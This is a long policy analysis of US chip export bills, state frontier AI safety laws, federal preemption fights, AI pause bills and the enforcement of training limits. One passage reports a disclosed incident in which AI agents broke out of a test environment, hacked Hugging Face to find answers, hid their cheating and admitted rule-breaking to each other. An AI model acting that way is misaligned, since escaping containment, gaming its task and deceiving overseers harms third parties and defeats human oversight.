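The agreement was narrower than the vote suggests. Mollenkamp reports in *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* that the committee voted along party lines to reject an amendment declaring that H200 sales to China endangered national security. Republicans were willing to ban chips that Trump already refused to sell, and to review his other sales, but not to condemn a sale he had just approved.

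In March the same committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act by 42 to 0. In mid-July news broke that Wicker's manager's amendment would contain all three bills. By then the House committee had approved versions of each, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026).

On 14 July Senate Democrats blocked debate on the defence bill that was carrying the chip bills. The vote to begin debate was 50 to 46, ten short of the 60 required. The Democrats' objections were unrelated to chips: they opposed military action against Iran and the bill's overall cost. The House passed its own version on 22 July by 219 to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. In September, while Xi Jinping was visiting Washington, Senate Democrats held a news conference to demand votes on the chip bills.

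Industry groups used the delay to ask congressional leaders to drop the location-tracking bill. The major AI companies opposed the restrictions, with the notable exception of Anthropic, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). At that point the three bills were in the Senate's text awaiting final negotiation, roughly where GAIN had been a year earlier.

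### Megaspeed and Jensen Huang

Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and has faced allegations of helping restricted chips reach China. It denies wrongdoing.

The disclosures about export licensing mattered more to the bills than the affair itself, though the affair drew the attention. On 19 November Mast released licensing records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers. Tencent had approval for 150,000 and Alibaba for 75,000, and both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Under the AI OVERWATCH Act, Congress would have seen such licences before the department granted them.

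According to a committee summary described in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*, Nvidia's lawyer, Tim Teter, told House members on 2 December that the Commerce Department had shown Nvidia its proposed conditions for the H200 sales. He said Nvidia had passed suggestions from Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, to the department. It is not clear whether the department adopted any of them.

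Huang's earlier statements also became a problem. In November 2025, while GAIN was still under negotiation, he said that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. Yet according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*, Teter had put Megaspeed on Nvidia's "no sell" list that June. Huang testified that he learned of this only later. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reported that at the Senate Banking Committee's hearing on 3 December, he conceded that smugglers were getting computers containing Nvidia chips into China but maintained that the company had followed the law.

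Within days of Huang's admission, sponsors of all three bills had called for adding them to the defence act, according to The Korea Times. Speaker Mike Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding chip restrictions. The White House contributed provisions on remote access to chips but did not endorse the package. The last consent the negotiators needed was from Senator Tim Scott of South Carolina, the Banking Committee's chairman, who gave it on 3 December, shortly before he opened the hearing.

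| Stage | GAIN AI Act, 2025 | AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH Acts, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Senate text | In the manager's amendment, and passed in October | In the manager's amendment from July, but no vote on the bill |
| House support | No matching provision in the defence bill | Foreign Affairs Committee approved versions of all three |
| White House | Lobbied against it | Added provisions without endorsing the bills |
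| Industry | Nvidia against, Microsoft and Amazon in favour | Trade groups against, Anthropic a notable exception |
| Final negotiation | Left out | Agreed, with Scott's consent on 3 December |
| Outcome | Trump signed the defence act without it | No law yet on 5 December |

### What was left to do on 5 December

Congressional leaders had not published the final text of the defence act by 5 December 2026, so neither chamber had voted on it. On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took the first procedural step on a shell bill, an almost empty measure that leaders fill in later. He hoped to use it to pass the defence act, the farm bill and money to keep the government open after 11 December. Thune said leaders would have to release the text over the weekend to meet that deadline (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*).

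Iran is again the main obstacle. Some Democrats want the package to cut off money for the war unless Congress authorises it. Twelve senators have also asked leaders to remove provisions on military cooperation with Israel, according to Yeni Safak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*. One of them, Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, cosponsored the AI OVERWATCH Act and might have to choose between supporting that chip bill and opposing the package it is in.

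A veto looks unlikely. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution think tank says Trump wants more defence spending and money for the war, so he will have to sign almost anything in the bill. Trump vetoed the defence act in December 2020 for reasons unrelated to chips, but Congress overrode him nine days later. If the package also funds the rest of the government, a veto could cause a shutdown.

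If Congress doesn't finish by 3 January, all three bills lapse and their sponsors must reintroduce them. That would probably only delay the restrictions, because Democratic leaders support them and their party will then control both chambers. But Trump could veto a separate chip bill without giving up his defence budget.

### Revenue, rivals and tracking

The companies' most obvious objection is lost revenue. At an illustrative $25,000 each, the 880,000 approved chips would have brought in $22 billion, and the government's 25% share would have been $5.5 billion. But Nvidia reported that H200 sales in China made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and current policy already bars it from selling Blackwell chips there. The bills would therefore cost Nvidia little at first, but they would make it harder for Trump to open the market later, which Huang had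 spent a year lobbying for.

A stronger objection is that shutting Nvidia out of China gives the Chinese chipmaker Huawei a protected home market, where it can earn money to improve its products. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* called this the best argument opponents had left after Huang's testimony. Americans for Responsible Innovation had answered it in a fact sheet for Republicans on Mast's committee, citing Chinese admissions that China could not beat the United States in AI without better chips.

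Another answer comes from May 2026, when Chinese companies had permission to buy H200s but Beijing's hesitation had stalled every purchase (Quartz, 2026). China's government can protect Huawei whatever Congress does. But this also weakens the case for the bills, because China loses less from a ban on chips it is reluctant to buy. Neither answer settles how much the controls slow China's AI developers.

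Some of the criticism of GAIN does not apply to the later bills. *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (Brookings, 2025) argued that the bill's right of first refusal would push down the price of American chips, because foreign buyers would know that an American company could take over the deal at the last minute. The AI OVERWATCH Act has no right of first refusal. The commentary also quoted Amazon and Microsoft executives as saying that they had a greater shortage of electricity or space than of chips, which raises the question of why they needed priority. Both companies donate to Brookings, but both supported GAIN, so their donations don't explain the article's opposition to the bill.

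The industry groups argued that tracking technology was unproven and, in their September letter to congressional leaders, that even the impression of more government control over American technology would make foreign customers distrust it. Nvidia's own tracking software does not resolve the concern about trust, because foreign buyers may accept a supplier's software more readily than a device ordered by Congress.

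Issa complained instead that Congress would be acting as a regulator and was not good at it. He suggested moving the congressional review to the start of the licensing process so that it would not hold up production. Mast defended the review by arguing that advanced chips were military technology, like the weapons whose sale Congress already reviews.

### How much the public contributed

The bills got most of the way through Congress before the scandal or the election. The committee votes came in January and March 2026, and the Senate text in July. Concern about China explains this progress well. After the January vote, Mast said his bill kept chips away from "Chinese commie spies", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026). The groups it listed as backing him included American Compass, Americans for Responsible Innovation and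 the lobbying arm of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank.

These three bills survived the final negotiation, unlike GAIN, which had also reached the Senate text. By then they had a House committee's support, the White House was editing the text instead of fighting it, the scandal had discredited their leading opponent, and Democrats were about to take over Congress. These things happened close together, so nobody can say exactly how much each one mattered. The change in the White House's position was probably the most important, because its opposition had done so much to defeat GAIN. The scandal may have caused that change, though Trump defended Huang throughout. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI expected a trade in which Trump got Huang back at Nvidia and legislators got more control over chips.

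The election gave Republican leaders a reason to settle the terms in December rather than leave them to a Democratic Congress in January. Voters thus indirectly changed the timetable for chip restrictions, though most were thinking about prices and democracy and had not asked for restrictions.

No one has published the kinds of evidence that a direct public role would produce, such as records of a surge in calls to congressional offices about chip exports before a vote, or a legislator switching sides and citing constituents' views. Another sign might be stronger support for the bills among members whose voters cared most about AI, but votes of 42 to 2 and 42 to 0 leave almost no differences to study. Polls show that most Americans favour export controls on AI technology, but pollsters have asked about them too rarely to show whether support grew between the two attempts.

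Warren came closest to claiming a public mandate. At the hearing on 3 December, she said that the American people had "spoken loudly in favor of aggressive action" on AI (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). But she gave this as a reason to regulate AI development in the next Congress. She argued for restricting chip sales because no American wanted the Chinese military to use American AI against the United States.

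Public opinion may have helped in a weaker way, by making the bills safe to support. Few legislators would expect to lose votes for being tough on China or Nvidia. The influencers who attacked the AI OVERWATCH Act were trying to make Republicans fear losing votes over it, but 42 members voted for the bill within a week.

People who want to limit AI contributed through the insider groups. Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbied for GAIN in 2025 and its successors in 2026, but it relied on arguments about American competitiveness and security, which do little to support a cap on American companies. Scott, whose consent completed the package, opened the hearing by describing a race to control machine intelligence and said, "Sitting this race out is not an option."

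## Getting limits on training through a legislature

American states have gone further than Congress in regulating frontier developers, but no state limits the size of the models a company may train. In California and New York, sponsors first proposed much stricter bills than their governors accepted.

### What California gave up

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers to have safety protocols, cybersecurity and a way to shut a model down before first training it, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the model's computing for a first violation and 30% for later ones. At the earlier estimate of $210 million for a run of 10^26 operations, the fine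 for a first violation could have been as high as $21 million.

In May 2024 the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which co-sponsored the bill, commissioned a poll. The *California Likely Voter Survey* reported that 77% of likely voters supported the bill, 55% of them strongly. In the opponents' poll, the *August 2024 California Statewide Survey* (2024), 28% supported it and 46% opposed it. The question in that poll included a warning that small start-ups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for disobeying "state bureaucrats", although the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Because the two polls conflicted, the governor had little reason to fear either.

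Organised opposition was easier to see. About 165 companies and organisations registered against the bill, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. The American Prospect reported that eight California Democrats in Congress urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, and former House speaker Nancy Pelosi also opposed it.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. SB 53, which he signed a year later, is open to the same criticism. It also starts at 10^26 operations, and it reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The two decisions are not quite contradictory,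 because a crude threshold does less damage when crossing it means publishing a safety plan. They suggest that Newsom cared more about what a law required than about its threshold.

SB 53 passed without the shutdown requirement, the duties before training or the annual audits. Legislators removed the audits only in the last weeks before it passed, along with several other provisions. The July 2025 draft would have made companies report a theft of model weights that created a safety risk, but the final version requires a report only if someone is hurt. Legislators also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

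It is hard to find out who asked for these changes. An Assembly committee considered the bill in secret along with 260 others, and amended it before releasing it. Dozens more edits followed a week later, after talks that included the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics. When San Francisco Public Press asked Wiener's staff who had requested which edit, they said they could not answer. This is the quiet lobbying that the political scientist Pepper Culpepper describes. Voters cannot punish anyone for a deletion if nobody admits responsibility for it.

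One change in the other direction came after a public committee hearing in which Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked Wiener why the bill's definition of a catastrophe started at 100 casualties. Legislators later lowered the number to 50.

### New York's bargain

New York's RAISE Act was stricter than SB 53 when the legislature passed it in June 2025. It prohibited companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed a rewrite that copied SB 53 almost word for word, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). She had a strong position because a New York governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that legislators amend it afterwards.

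The sponsors, Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores, won back some of what the bill had lost. Companies must report an incident within 72 hours, and a reasonable belief that one has happened is enough to require a report. A new state office, funded by fees on developers, will enforce the law, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). But the final law drops the ban on releasing unsafe models. It also determines which companies are covered by their revenue instead of their spending on computing, so it can miss a developer with billions in investment and few customers. Hochul signed the amendments in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

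| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53 | RAISE Act as first passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties before training starts | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ban on releasing dangerous models | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine for repeat violations | 30% of computing cost | $1 million | $30 million | $3 million |

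Public support probably helped get some law passed in each state. In a survey by the advocacy group TechEquity, 70% of Californians favoured strong AI laws, and both governors boasted of leading the country on AI safety. But no published account shows that voters kept any particular clause from being removed. Newsom's veto message suggests one reason a governor might resist public demand. It begins by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and the states with the most power over frontier developers would also lose the most if those developers left.

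### The fight over state laws

A federal statute could override even these modest laws. In May 2025 the House narrowly passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The Senate version would have made states give up enforcement to qualify for broadband money from a $42 billion programme.

The 99 to 1 vote that removed the ban that July makes the opposition look more solid than it was. Republicans held 53 Senate seats, and four of their senators had objected loudly from the start, according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. If no other Republican had joined them, those four and the 47 Democrats would have had 51 votes, just enough to remove the ban. Then one of the four, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, made a deal with the ban's author, Ted Cruz of Texas, to cut it to five years and exempt some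 state laws. On the same assumption, the opponents would then have had 50 votes, and a tie would have kept the ban in the bill.

Blackburn abandoned the deal in less than a day. Cruz said it could have "passed easily" if she had not, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. He then joined almost every other senator in voting to remove the ban.

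Blackburn heard opposition to the ban from many groups. More than 60,000 people signed a petition against it (Common Sense Media, *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate*, 2025), and the governors who objected included 17 from her own party (Inside Privacy, *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*). Blackburn had long worked on children's online safety and artists' rights, and she told the Senate that Congress "has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology". Public pressure probably mattered here, but it concerned harms that people could already see and had little to do with frontier training.

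After a second attempt failed in the 2025 defence act, President Trump tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal law already overrides conflicting state rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

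The group may well be right about the law, but a state that is sued can weaken its act before a court rules. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act. In May 2026, before any judge had ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a weaker one based mainly on notices. The state had already postponed the act in 2025, so the lawsuits were not the only reason for the change.

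### Why stopping a bill is easier

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a trade in their draft Great American AI Act. Frontier developers would accept audits, and for three years states could not regulate how companies build models. Two technology trade associations supported the draft, according to Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said it could not be the basis for "productive dialogue". The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, would not accept any limit on state regulation. Two weeks after the draft came out, Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026) announced the groups' joint letter.

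Groups like these can oppose a bill together because they don't have to agree on what should replace it. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes critics of the 2025 moratorium. The Teamsters union was worried about workers, the conservative Institute for Family Studies about pornographic deepfakes, and a fair housing group about consumers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a federal plan first. To pass a limit on training, the same organisations would have to agree on a threshold, an agency and penalties, and most of them have never taken a position on frontier training.

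Committees add to the difficulty. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the Great American AI Act would have gone to as many as eight House committees as a single bill. Its sponsors split it up, and 11 of the resulting bills got through the science committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which went to a different committee.

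Deadlock in Congress helps campaigners keep state laws in force, but it also helps companies by leaving developers free to train whatever they like.

The companies have a reasonable argument for a single national standard, but it is much weaker for frontier developers, because New York based most of its law on California's. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, says that some state rules on online safety conflict and that small firms suffer most.

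### From the Hugging Face attack to a bill for a pause

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for answers to their assigned task. The agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking the rules, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*.

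Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days later. A public scare can speed up a bill without making it address the danger, and this bill might not have applied to the attack. It excludes incidents that occur during "structured testing", and it covers systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack began in an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released.

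In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could "kill us all in a decade". On 12 September Amodei published an essay that called for slower development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

Trump rejected the idea within two days. He called the danger a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of any industry had ever requested rules that could bankrupt them. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, used the executives' statements as an argument against a law. He said companies could slow down themselves if they wanted to, but a moratorium would make America lose its lead over China. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that neither party had united behind a plan. Thom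 Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, disagreed with the word "hoax" but still wanted industry to write the first rules.

In mid-September, Newsom ordered California's agencies to study new safety rules, including whether to require a kill switch, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). He had vetoed a bill with that requirement two years earlier.

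Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act later that month. The House text sets the threshold for the pause at 10^25 operations and lets the new AI department's secretary adjust it every year, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. During the pause, developers could not modify or fine-tune covered models. Taken literally, this would stop them from retraining a released model to fix a safety flaw.

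On the day Sanders introduced the bill, Altman and Amodei told the United Nations Security Council that their companies were prepared to slow down. In KMUW's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development*, Casar responded to such offers by calling a voluntary commitment a "pinky promise" that a company can take back. The day before Altman and Amodei spoke, Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected international regulation of AI. One of his earlier executive orders had also ruled out mandatory licences for new models.

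### Reworking the FRONTIER Act

After the election, Trahan began rewriting the FRONTIER Act for a Democratic Congress. The July text would have blocked new state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Her outline of 19 November would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. The new version would also require developers to disclose recursive self-improvement and submit it to audits. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

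The rewrite removes the main objection of unions and state officials, but also most of what industry and many Republicans would have received in exchange for the audits. Schruers's trade group wants one rule for all 50 states, and a federal minimum would let California and New York keep adding requirements of their own.

The exact wording matters for any attempt to limit training in a single state. The June draft would have blocked state laws on how companies develop models, including a cap on training. The July text covered only its three areas, so a state cap might have survived, though developers would have argued in court that it didn't. Under Trahan's outline, a state law that went further than Congress would be much more likely to survive. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who has written an AI safety bill, objects to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime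 in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

### Counting votes for 2027

Democrats will hold 260 of the 435 House seats when the new Congress meets in January, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*. Republicans are favoured in two Louisiana runoffs on 12 December, and winning both would give them 175. In the Senate, Democrats will have 56 of the 100 seats, counting independents such as Sanders who sit with them.

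The table assumes that every member votes. The last column shows what happens if about a tenth of Democrats (26 representatives and 6 senators) vote no.

| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed if all Democrats vote yes | Republicans needed if a tenth vote no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 0 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 4 | 10 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 30 | 56 |
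| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 | 17 |

Even if united, Democrats would need the votes of a quarter of Republican senators to override a veto by Trump. Congress has overridden fewer than one veto in twenty. Democrats could abolish the 60-vote rule by majority vote, but Trump could still veto the bill until his term ends in January 2029. Budget bills are exempt from the 60-vote rule, but their provisions have to be mainly about money, and a limit on training is not.

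The Sanders-Casar bill could fail in the House. If no Republican voted for it, losing 43 Democrats would defeat it, and many of the party's new members won in conservative districts. Some newcomers would help. William Lawrence, elected to the House from Michigan, campaigned for a pause on AI development, and Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed wants to ban superintelligence, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But it is unlikely that four Republican senators would vote for a pause that Trump calls unnecessary, and even less likely that eleven would. Unless there is a disaster or the president changes his mind, the bill has no realistic chance of becoming law before 2029.

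A reworked FRONTIER Act could pass the House comfortably. The earlier version had 11 cosponsors from both parties, and Hakeem Jeffries, who is in line to be speaker, has praised Trahan's work. To get 60 votes in the Senate, its sponsors would probably have to restore some protection from state laws, and Trump would want more protection than most Democrats would accept. The bill's power to suspend dangerous development comes closest to limiting training, so it is an obvious provision for opponents to try to remove in negotiations.

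The AI Kill Switch Act has a better chance of reaching 60 votes. It has a Republican sponsor, it lets companies keep training, and Lieu, who wants Congress to pass it before January, will be the fourth-ranking Democrat in the House. The bill would give its emergency powers to Trump's homeland security department, which might make him more willing to sign it. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act is another candidate. Hawley, a Republican, describes it as putting "a little more process" around tests that the administration already does informally. But the bill would make tests compulsory before release, and Trump may see that as a form of licensing.

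None of these bills looks able to win the 67 Senate votes needed to override a presidential veto. The Senate does form large majorities on easier questions. On 9 November it voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits that is also meant to protect households from data centres' electricity costs.

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) that the threat of a veto leaves room only for light regulation. The vote counts support him for the next two years, but they don't show whether light regulation would be enough.

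Time is also short, as the Democrats' plan for their first 100 days focuses on the cost of living, healthcare and investigations of the administration, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wants a pause at the top of the first day's agenda, but the plan follows what most voters said they cared about. Some incoming committee leaders are also lobbying against a special committee on AI because it would take work away from their own.

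State legislatures may act sooner. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November and will hold 30 governorships. Wiener won a seat in Congress, so California's next training bill will need a new sponsor.

### Britain's choice to wait

A British government faces far fewer obstacles. With a majority in the House of Commons, it can usually pass the bills it wants. The House of Lords can delay most bills by only about a year, and nobody can veto them. A campaign for a British law therefore depends on persuading ministers, who decide which bills get time in Parliament.

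In September 2026 a British parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill. But Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, as Business Quarter reported in December 2026 in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*. His office said on 30 November that he would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks.

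That order can be defended because the largest training runs mostly take place in the United States, so a British limit would stop few of them, and companies could move the rest. But an agreement on principles would still need national laws to enforce it, and the American president has told the United Nations that he does not want international rules. If Burnham waits for the United States, Britain may have no bill either. The parliamentarians who backed ControlAI's call for binding rules cannot make the government introduce one.

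## Making the limits hold after they pass

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but no government has enforced a cap on AI training. Most evidence on whether such limits hold therefore comes from export controls, which smugglers have evaded on a large scale.

### What enforcement needs

Large clusters are fairly easy to find. Epoch AI has no inspection powers, but its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

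Smaller or hidden clusters take more work to find. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a draft treaty under which governments would combine chipmakers' records with compulsory reporting, electricity data, surprise inspections and tips from whistleblowers. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. They reject voluntary registration because they expect the American and Chinese governments would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

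Checking what the chips are doing is harder. An inspector has to tell whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers. Scher and colleagues would start by giving inspectors continuous physical access. They hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips will eventually replace many of the visits, but remote methods are at an early stage.

Inspectors would need skills that AI companies pay very well for. The Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reported that the American government's AI testing centre gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. At the rental price used earlier, $10 million would pay for less than half of one training run of 10^25 operations.

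BIS, which enforces the chip rules, is larger but overstretched. Its head, Kessler (2026), told a House committee in *FY27 BIS Budget* that BIS's enforcement unit had 299 positions, a budget of $122 million and 25 officials overseas. Kessler said the unit had more cases and leads than it could handle. The administration asked Congress for 669 positions, $301 million and 65 officials overseas.

Extra money would help only if the staff stayed. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reported that turnover at the bureau was nearly 20% and that the number of licences it processed had fallen by about 25%. At that turnover rate, an enforcement unit of 669 would have to replace about 130 people a year to stay the same size.

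### Smuggling and penalties

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the AI computing power there. The 90% confidence range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. These chips are spread among many buyers, but a single developer with all of them could do about 2.3 × 10^27 operations in 100 days, almost enough to train a 2026 frontier model.

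Epoch AI estimated the number in two ways. For the first, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, assuming that around a quarter of the total had come to light but allowing for anything from 10% to 80%. This gave a median of 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the likely number of grey-market sellers in China by what each sells in a year, which gave 700,000.

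The two results are close, but both have very wide ranges, and about 90% of the alleged total comes from two unproven cases. In one, American prosecutors accuse people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of hardware. In the other, the Singaporean company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing processors may not have gone to China.

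Customs records provide separate evidence, as China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Some buyers barely hide their purchases, since selling these chips is legal inside China. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, used Chinese government records to identify universities and institutes that bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million.

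The penalties BIS imposed rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, according to Kessler. But the three settlements Kessler described, which totaled $383 million, involved chipmaking equipment, design software and car electronics. The AI chip case Kessler mentioned was still at the indictment stage.

Whether a fine deters smuggling depends on the profit and the chance of getting caught. Suppose a smuggler buys $100 million of chips and resells them for 1.5 to 2 times the price, the mark-up Epoch AI reports, making a profit of $50 million to $100 million. If the authorities catch one deal in four, the fine must exceed $200 million to $400 million before the trade loses money on average. A shell company can close without paying, so prison matters more than fines for the people behind it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that new agents would pay for themselves through fines,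 according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). That gives the bureau a reason to pursue large companies that can pay, even when smaller smugglers do more harm.

Fines for breaking a training law could also be too small. Under the FRONTIER Act, an ordinary violation would cost at most $1 million a day. A 100-day run of 2.5 × 10^27 operations costs about $5 billion at $3 per chip-hour, so fines for a single violation lasting the whole run would add at most about 2% to the cost. The prison terms and loss of authorisation in Sanders and Casar's bill would be much harder to treat as a business expense.

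### Ways round a limit

Epoch AI's estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, a practice the November rule now restricts. A limit on training in the United States would also tempt American developers to rent chips abroad, for example in Malaysia. Congress could deal with most of this by applying the limit to American companies wherever they train, but that would not stop researchers from leaving to found a company in another country.

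A developer can also split a training run between several sites. The computers have to exchange updates to the weights, so slow connections delay training, but Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres in 2023. The total compute stays the same, so the developer would still be breaking the law, but the run would be harder to notice. The 2,900 H100s needed for 10^25 operations in 100 days could be spread over ten sites, each drawing about as much power as 250 American homes. A regulator would need to connect the sites through sales records, network traffic or an informant.

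The cheapest way around a limit is to start from a model that someone else has trained. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and train the model further. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B. A company could double either total without exceeding 10^25.

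Legislators have to decide whether a model's original training counts toward the limit when someone adapts it. A company could legally adapt a published model of any size if the original training is excluded, but if it is included, a university would break the limit as soon as it started adapting a very large model. Scher and colleagues worry particularly about a breakthrough in adapting existing models, because it could make small training runs dangerous with little warning.

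Developers can get a similar benefit without the weights through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers to huge numbers of questions. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) told a Senate committee that Chinese laboratories were doing this at scale.

### How the AI Diffusion Rule lapsed

A later government can weaken a limit even if no one evades it. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers, with conditions on where buyers could install chips and how they had to secure them, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it.

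Dropping the rule also seems to have opened a gap in older controls. Since 2022, Feith explained, American rules had stopped Chinese companies from buying advanced chips at home or through foreign subsidiaries. The Biden administration folded those restrictions into the Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration stopped enforcing without formally replacing it. Chinese companies still couldn't import Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but their subsidiaries in Malaysia or Singapore apparently could buy servers containing them. On 31 May 2026, more than a year after the gap appeared, BIS said such sales needed a licence.

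Anthropic had warned in April 2025 that even delaying the rule would give China time to smuggle chips through other countries. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it had an interest in strict controls, but the later evidence supports its warning. Feith, who favours tougher controls, thought there were some good reasons for abandoning the rule, but the damage came from dropping it before a replacement was ready.

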